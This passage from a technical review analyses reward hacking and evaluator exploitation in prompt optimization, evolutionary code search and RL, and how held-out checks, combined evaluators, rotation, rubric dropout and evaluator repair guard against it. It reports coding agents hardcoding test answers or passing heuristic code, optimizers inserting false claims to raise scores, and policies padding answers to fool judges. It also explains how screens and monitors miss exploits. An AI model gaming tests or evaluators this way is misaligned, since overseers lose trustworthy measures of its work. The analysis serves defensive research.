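Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, found further signs that prompt optimizers fit their data less closely than one might fear. In ordinary machine learning, the training algorithm uses a gradient to determine how to change each weight to reduce the error. Textual-gradient methods use written criticism in the same way to revise a prompt. If the analogy were accurate, training on wrong answers should make the prompt much worse.

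The researchers tested this on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operations. They replaced the correct answers in the training set with wrong ones and ran the optimizer for ten rounds of three questions. The final prompts never scored significantly worse on the test set than prompts trained on correct answers. With 30 runs per setting, each comparison had about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect. The versions that also used a validation set had only five runs per setting and a 12% chance of detecting such an effect, so those results provide little evidence.

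In a longer experiment, the optimizer made ten passes through 30 training questions. Accuracy on these questions was about the same after ten passes as after one. When the training answers were wrong, the optimized prompts did not lead the model to reproduce them. For the science questions, the wrong answer was always the next option on the list, but the optimizer did not learn this rule, even though it could be stated in one sentence. Melcer and colleagues think the optimizer mostly teaches general habits, such as reasoning in steps, and rarely uses what is specific to one question.

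A prompt can exploit an evaluator even when its advice is general. In the logic puzzles, the correct answer for a character is occasionally "unknown", but the model gave this answer too often. One of the best prompts included the false claim that the puzzles always have definite answers, which raised accuracy because "unknown" was usually wrong. The researchers call this prevalence hacking. They traced the instruction to feedback from a language-model critic, which wrongly gave a definite answer for a puzzle without one. When the feedback contained the correct answers, the prompts usually contained milder and more truthful advice, and accuracy was lower.

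A held-out test would not catch this exploit if "unknown" were equally rare in it. The failure to memorize wrong answers therefore eases concern about overfitting to single examples, but not about exploiting patterns found throughout the evaluator.

### The missing one-shot comparison

None of these studies compares an optimized prompt with the best of many independently written prompts using the same amount of computation. Melcer and colleagues come closest, with an arm in which a model tried to improve the prompt without seeing any training data. The rewritten prompts beat the original on the science questions and the arithmetic, but textual gradients did even better on the arithmetic. Each rewrite in that arm started from the previous one, so it was not one-shot sampling. The methods also used different amounts of computation, and the study measured accuracy without counting exploits.

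In another of their experiments, on the logic puzzles, they generated between one and five new prompts per round and kept the best only if it improved the validation score. With five candidates, this clearly beat accepting every new prompt without a check, but with one candidate it did not. Much of the benefit in that setting seems to come from having more prompts to choose from, independently of the feedback.

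Lumer and colleagues' "hand-written" baseline doesn't fill the gap either, because they made it by deleting the memorized answers from the optimized prompt, so it kept the rules the search had found. It recovered about 57% of the gain on 100 test tasks, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. SocioHack did compare evolutionary prompting with best-of-n using the same number of attempts, but its search evolved individual strategies rather than a standing prompt.

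The number of tokens needed for a proper comparison would be fairly easy to estimate. In the one run for which Wahi recorded token use, diagnosing failures and writing and grading the edit took about 15,000 tokens, and running the evaluation suite took about 45 million. Because testing uses almost all the tokens, an arm of independently written prompts and an arm of optimized prompts would use roughly the same number if they tested equally many prompts. Both arms would need a gold score at the end, because a prompt with a deleted rubric could win in either.

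## Tests of held-out, combined, rotating and refreshed evaluators

An engineer who suspects that an evaluator has flaws can protect a search in five ways. The engineer can keep a second evaluator out of the search and use it once, on the finished result, or consult a second evaluator in every round. The engineer can also combine the scores of several evaluators, change the tests, criteria or judges between rounds, or repair the evaluator after seeing what the search exploited.

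| Design | Chance error | Systematic flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out check, used once at the end | Measures it | Reveals a flaw that the check does not share |
| Held-out check, used in every round | Reduces it, but the search also starts to fit the check | Blocks a flaw that the check does not share, and exposes the check's own flaws to the search |
| Several evaluators combined | Averages out independent errors | Can block a flaw in a few of them, depending on the rule |
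| Tests, criteria or judges rotated | Removes it if stored candidates are re-scored | Can weaken a flaw that only some of the variants have |
| Evaluator retrained or repaired | Little effect, unless the repair adds new test cases | Removes flaws that the search has already found |

### A held-out check at the end

Even after thousands of rounds of search, a check used only once gives a fair estimate because no candidate could have adapted to it. Using the check to choose among a few finalists inflates the winner's score only slightly. If ten finalists each get about half of 4,000 held-out cases right, and their errors are independent, the winner's score is too high by about 1.2 percentage points on average.

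Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, an undated advice page for AlphaEvolve users, recommends evaluating programs with fixed random seeds and validating the winners on held-out data after the experiment. A seed is the number from which an evaluator generates its random test cases. Fixing it gives every candidate the same cases, so none scores higher by getting easier ones.

However, a fixed seed also gives the search a stable target. Suppose a scheduling evaluator always uses the same 20 workloads. An edit that makes one of them finish 10% sooner and the other 19 finish 0.2% later improves the average by 0.31%, so the search keeps it. New workloads will rarely resemble the one that sped up, so the edit will make them finish about 0.2% later.

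The two recommendations belong together because the fixed seed lets chance gains build up, and held-out cases from other seeds measure how large those gains are. But validation after the experiment can't undo them. If the winner fails, the archive may no longer hold a good program that doesn't exploit the evaluator, as happened in the long cache-eviction run described earlier.

Google Cloud offers these two measures against exploitation of the evaluation function in general, such as the use of leaked test data or floating-point edge cases. Held-out data should expose a program that has stored leaked answers. It may not expose a rounding flaw, because the same scoring code can make the same mistake on new data. Google Cloud also suggests keeping the scoring logic in a file that the model can't see, and checking for evaluations that finish within microseconds, which probably means that the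 program has hardcoded its answers.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) benchmark how well hidden tests work in practice. They gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems and ten minutes for each. The agents could read, run and edit the visible tests. The researchers held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and ran these after the agent finished. They also checked for edits to the test files and asked language models to judge the code. People then reviewed the submissions that any of these methods flagged.

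The researchers separate clear exploits, such as hardcoded answers, from heuristic solutions, which work on many inputs but don't solve the general problem. A heuristic program might solve small inputs by brute force and always answer 0 for large ones. On the 145 problems with sound tests, three commercial agents made 435 submissions, and nine passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Two of the nine contained hardcoded answers, three were heuristics, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

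Hidden tests also missed some bad programs. Three heuristic solutions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed every visible and hidden test. The hidden tests were drawn at random from the same suite as the visible ones, so they had the same gaps. Such tests are good at catching programs that have memorized particular cases, but not programs that exploit a kind of case the suite lacks.

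The language-model judges did better. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. But Gabor and colleagues had only 12 confirmed exploits to test the judges on, and only about four of these, according to their tables, were on problems with sound tests. A judge that misses half of all exploits would still have a 6% chance of catching all four. People reviewed only flagged submissions and a few others, so an exploit that escaped every detector would also be missing from the count. The agents wrote their code without feedback from the judges, so the result is weak evidence of how well a judge would work if a search queried it repeatedly.

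### A held-out check in every round

If a search uses a held-out check to decide which candidates survive, the check becomes part of the score. This happens even if the generator never sees the results, because selection alone favors candidates that pass. GEPA uses its validation set this way, and in the earlier news-report experiment its validation gains were about twice its gains on new topics. The Ladder and the reusable holdout limit what each query reveals, which slows the exploitation of chance error but not of other kinds of error.

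Checking in every round keeps exploits out of the archive. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes Vesper, an evolutionary system with such a check. Coding agents write the programs, and the evaluator scores them. A separate agent then reads each program's code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs that this agent rejects cannot become parents.

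The researchers tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square, where the score is the sum of the radii. Each setting had two runs of 40 million tokens. In some settings the agents could search a database of all earlier attempts.

| Model that wrote the programs | Access to history | Screening | Programs per run | Rejected per run | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | Yes | 338 | 26 | 2.63599 |
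| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | Yes | 568 | 92 | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | No | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | Yes | 101 | 0 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0 | 2.61232 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | No | 90 | – | 2.63598 |

Without screening, the highest score from GPT-5.2-Codex was above ten billion, which is impossible. The researchers removed all scores above 3 before reporting the best valid one. The limit could be tighter, because the circles' total area is at most 1 and the sum of their 26 radii is therefore at most √(26/π), or about 2.88. A single line of code could have rejected these exploits with almost no extra computation.

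The researchers conclude that screening improved the search with the stronger model, but the table does not support this. The best valid score with screening was the same in one comparison and lower in the other three. Screening used part of the token budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs. On this task, the unscreened runs also found excellent valid programs, even though their exploits could become parents. However, a user who took the top program from those runs would have received an exploit.

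A screening agent is most useful against exploits that a simple limit can't detect because their scores are believable. The researchers didn't check its verdicts by hand, so it is unclear how many rejected programs were real exploits and how many exploits it missed. Even a low miss rate can be too high in a search. If a run proposes 26 exploits and the screen has an independent 10% chance of missing each one, at least one gets through 94% of the time. To keep that chance below 5%, the miss rate could be no more than about 0.2%. Once an exploit enters the archive, its descendants can inherit whatever made it look legitimate.

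A search that screens candidates in every round still needs a final check by a different evaluator that the search has not used. The survivors have all passed the screen, so a final verdict from the agent that screened them would add almost nothing.

### Combining several evaluators

Suppose five evaluators each give the current program 50 points. An exploit raises one evaluator's score by 10 points and leaves the other four unchanged. An honest change raises all five scores by 1 point. Which change the search keeps depends on how it combines the scores.

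| Rule for combining the scores | Gain from the exploit | Gain from the honest change |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 1 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 1 |
| Average minus half the variance | −6 | 1 |
| Average, when all five evaluators share the flaw | 10 | 1 |
| Lowest score, when all five share the flaw | 10 | 1 |

Averaging reduces the exploit's gain from 10 points to 2, but it still beats the honest change. Taking the lowest score rejects the exploit, because four evaluators give it no points. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement also rejects it, because the exploit's five scores have a variance of 16. But if all five evaluators share the flaw, they agree about the exploit, and none of these rules separates it from a real improvement.

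Another option, suggested by Google Cloud, is to give less weight to a part of the score that the search optimizes at the expense of the others. In this example, the exploited evaluator would have to count for less than 10% of the total instead of 20%. But the engineer must already know which evaluator is flawed, and Google Cloud warns that finding good weights may take two or three trial runs.

The lowest-score rule also has drawbacks. It rejects a change that gains 5 points on four evaluators and loses 1 on the fifth, although the average rises by 3.8. The rule works only if the evaluators share a common scale. If one strict evaluator had started at 40 and the others at 50, exploiting the strict one would raise the lowest score by 10 points and the honest change would raise it by only 1, so the rule would choose the exploit.

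Coste and colleagues tested these three ways of combining scores in their 2023 experiments with noisy reward models, described earlier. Their five reward models learned from the same data and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the examples. With the noisy labels, best-of-n still over-optimized against the average, but with up to 12,500 draws it did not over-optimize against the lowest score or the average minus a variance penalty. All three rules raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over the average for single reward models.

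Under RL, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it without a small KL penalty. The same five evaluators limited over-optimization better in best-of-n, which is one-shot, than in RL, which is iterative. This fits the idea that repeated feedback can lead an optimizer to exploit flaws that all five share, but RL also moved the model much farther from its starting point than best-of-n did, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback.

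A panel of different language models should share fewer flaws than five copies of one reward model. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics without giving it the correct answers. An evaluator read each solution, and the reward was the log probability that it would answer yes to "Is the answer correct?" When the model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%.

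When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer again and again. Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and three fixed models from other developers. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way. Most of the evaluators accepted the same formulaic reasoning.

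Averaging the log probabilities was fairly cautious, because a single low probability reduces the score sharply. Suppose that three evaluators are 99% sure that a wrong answer is correct and the fourth gives it a probability of 1%. Its average probability is 74.5%, which beats an honest answer that all four put at 50%. But the honest answer has the higher average log probability, −0.69 against −1.16. An exploit that fooled only three of the four evaluators would therefore have gained little if the fourth had firmly rejected it. The collapse suggests that the evaluators largely shared a flaw. If so, taking the lowest of the four scores might not have helped much either, though Rentschler and Roberts did not test this.

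### Changing the evaluator between rounds

Rotation can fail in an evolutionary search because the archive stores old scores. If the search uses only one of the same five evaluators in each round, the flawed evaluator might give the exploit 60 points in round 1, and the archive stores that score. Legitimate changes then gain 1 point per round from the other evaluators. A program without the exploit that starts at 50 needs at least ten rounds to reach 60, and until then the search favors the exploit as a parent. If the search re-scores its stored programs in round 2, the exploit drops to 50 and falls behind a legitimate program with 51.

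Without re-scoring, rotation can even make exploitation easier. An exploit of any one evaluator can enter the archive in a round that uses that evaluator, and then keep its score. The search can therefore exploit the flaws of all five evaluators instead of just one. Similarly, a candidate can enter the archive with a lucky score from a new random seed and keep that score.

Vesper's archive holds up to 25 programs. In a run of 200 rounds with one new program each, re-scoring a full archive every round would add 5,000 evaluations to the original 200. Re-scoring only the chosen parent and the current best program would add at most 400. This would catch the exploits that matter most, because a stored program affects later rounds mainly when the search selects it.

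RL has no archive of old scores, because each step scores new answers. The effect of rotation then depends on how the training algorithm treats reward size. If it uses raw rewards, rotating the five evaluators amounts to averaging them over time, and the exploit wins by 2 points to 1. GRPO, however, divides rewards by the standard deviation within each group. In a group of exploits and honest changes, the exploits score higher on one step in five and lower on the other four, and the 10-point margin counts for no more than a 1-point margin. Rotation with GRPO therefore works more like a majority vote, which the exploit loses.

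*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of varying the criteria. Each training prompt comes with a rubric, a list of about 30 weighted criteria on average. A language-model judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. Many criteria are generic, such as asking for a well-organized answer, so one surface habit can earn points on many prompts. The method removes a random part of the rubric at each training step. The judge scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their rewards comparable.

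The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both used the full rubrics to grade the model's answers to questions outside the training set. The stronger judge costs at least 20 times as much per token, so it would be too expensive to score every training answer.

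With the full rubric at every step, the stronger judge's medical score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The training judge's score kept rising, to 72%, and the gap between the two judges widened from 29 to 44 points. Dropout hardly changed the peak, but it slowed the decline. The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600.

| Questions | Model size (parameters) | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
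|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 8 billion | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Medical | 4 billion | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Medical | 1.7 billion | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Science | 8 billion | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Science | 4 billion | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| Science | 1.7 billion | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout raised the score in 11 of the 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other, but the researchers ran nearly every setting only once. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout, whose two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%. The table contains the better run, and the other was slightly below the result with the full rubric. The medical gains could therefore be due to chance, while the largest science gains, of five to seven points, are harder to explain that way.

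Dropout helped most clearly for the largest model on science questions, but most of the problem remained. Dropping half of the criteria narrowed the gap between the judges from 37.2 to 29.5 points. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping early would have helped more, since the model peaked at 67.5% without dropout and scored 57.4% late in training with it. Finding that peak takes only a few dozen evaluations by the stronger judge, though picking the highest score slightly overstates it.

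The effect may be modest partly because dropout varies the criteria but not the judge. At step 600 on the science questions, the training judge wrongly accepted 43.4% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 0.1%, by the stronger judge's standard. Changing which criteria are used at each step does not make the judge less lenient.

Repetition within a rubric also weakens dropout. If three criteria express the same requirement, dropping half of the rubric's criteria at random removes all three only about one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and kept or dropped each group as a whole, which removes the requirement half of the time. This raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in their six comparisons. The 2.8-point gain is doubtful because it comes from the setting with two runs of each kind, and the other pair of runs favored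 ordinary dropout by 1.1 points.

Rubric Dropout adds little computation. It needs no extra judge calls, because the judge already grades all the criteria in one call, and grouping the criteria takes one pass over their text before training. The method also barely affected the reward on training prompts. Dropping too many criteria does harm, however. With 60% removed, the largest model's medical score was half a point lower than with the full rubric, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good.

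Rotation should help more if one of the variants lacks the flaw. Rentschler and Roberts tried something close to this after their panel failed. For a small share of the training prompts, they showed the evaluator the correct answer before asking whether the solution was right. The model in training couldn't tell which prompts these were. When the evaluator saw the answers for 10% of the prompts, accuracy stayed stable in long training, and with 1% it declined only slightly.

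The size of the penalties may explain why, surprisingly, 1% was enough. Suppose that empty assurances raise the probability of a yes from 95% to 99% on ordinary prompts, a gain of 0.04 in log probability. On a prompt with a known answer, the same trick might lower the probability for a wrong solution to 0.1%, a loss of 6.9. Averaged over all prompts, the loss from the 1% is then 0.07, which exceeds the gain from the other 99%. This argument depends on the training algorithm, which subtracted the group's average reward but did not divide by the standard deviation. Standard GRPO does divide by it, which would have shrunk the rare large penalties, so 1% might not be enough with that algorithm.

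### Repairing the evaluator

The last design updates the evaluator in response to what the search has found. If the evaluator is a program, an engineer can add a missing check, as Poudel and colleagues did when they began counting the tokens that a policy kept. The repair has to address the mechanism behind the exploit, and many of SocioHack's patches did not. A learned reward model has no single line of code to fix, so developers collect new preference data on the latest model's answers and retrain the reward model.

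*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* simulates four rounds of this process. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) optimizes a model against a reward model trained on people's preferences. In each round, the current model gave two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters chose the better one. The researchers then trained a new reward model, which had 70 million parameters in the main experiments, and optimized a language model against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran nearly every setting with eight random seeds.

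New data helps because it contains the answers that optimization has produced. The first reward model was trained only on the original model's answers, and the policy optimized against it collapsed to negative gold scores beyond about 200 nats. When the policy restarted from the original model in each round, gold scores in the fourth round stayed positive at these distances. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank with each round, though most methods gained little after the third. Some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

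How well the process worked depended on what the researchers carried over from one round to the next:

| Carried over | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest data only; a sample of fixed size; all data so far | All data worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward models | Latest model only; combined scores; averaged weights | Combining gave no clear benefit with small reward models, and more with larger ones |
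| Language model | Latest model; a blend of earlier models; the original model | Restarting from the original was the most reliable |

Each new reward model takes more compute to train when all the data is kept. With 1,000 new pairs per round, the fourth model is trained on 4,000 pairs, and the four training runs together process 10,000 pairs instead of 4,000. Raters label the same number of pairs either way. Reward models trained on just the latest 1,000 pairs also did much better than the first one, so the benefit did not come only from having more data.

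Restarting the language model discards all the earlier optimization, so the developer does four full training runs and uses only the last. But it also removes the exploits the model has learned. A model that continued from round to round over-optimized again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Blending it with its earlier version gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs. Once the evaluator is repaired, a model that rarely produces the old exploit is a better starting point than one that has to unlearn it.

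Repeatedly repairing an evaluator may still leave unnoticed flaws. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluators and models that adapt to each other often develop shared blind spots instead of removing them. The simulation of iterated RLHF could not have detected a blind spot in its gold model, because that model both labeled the new data and measured the final result.
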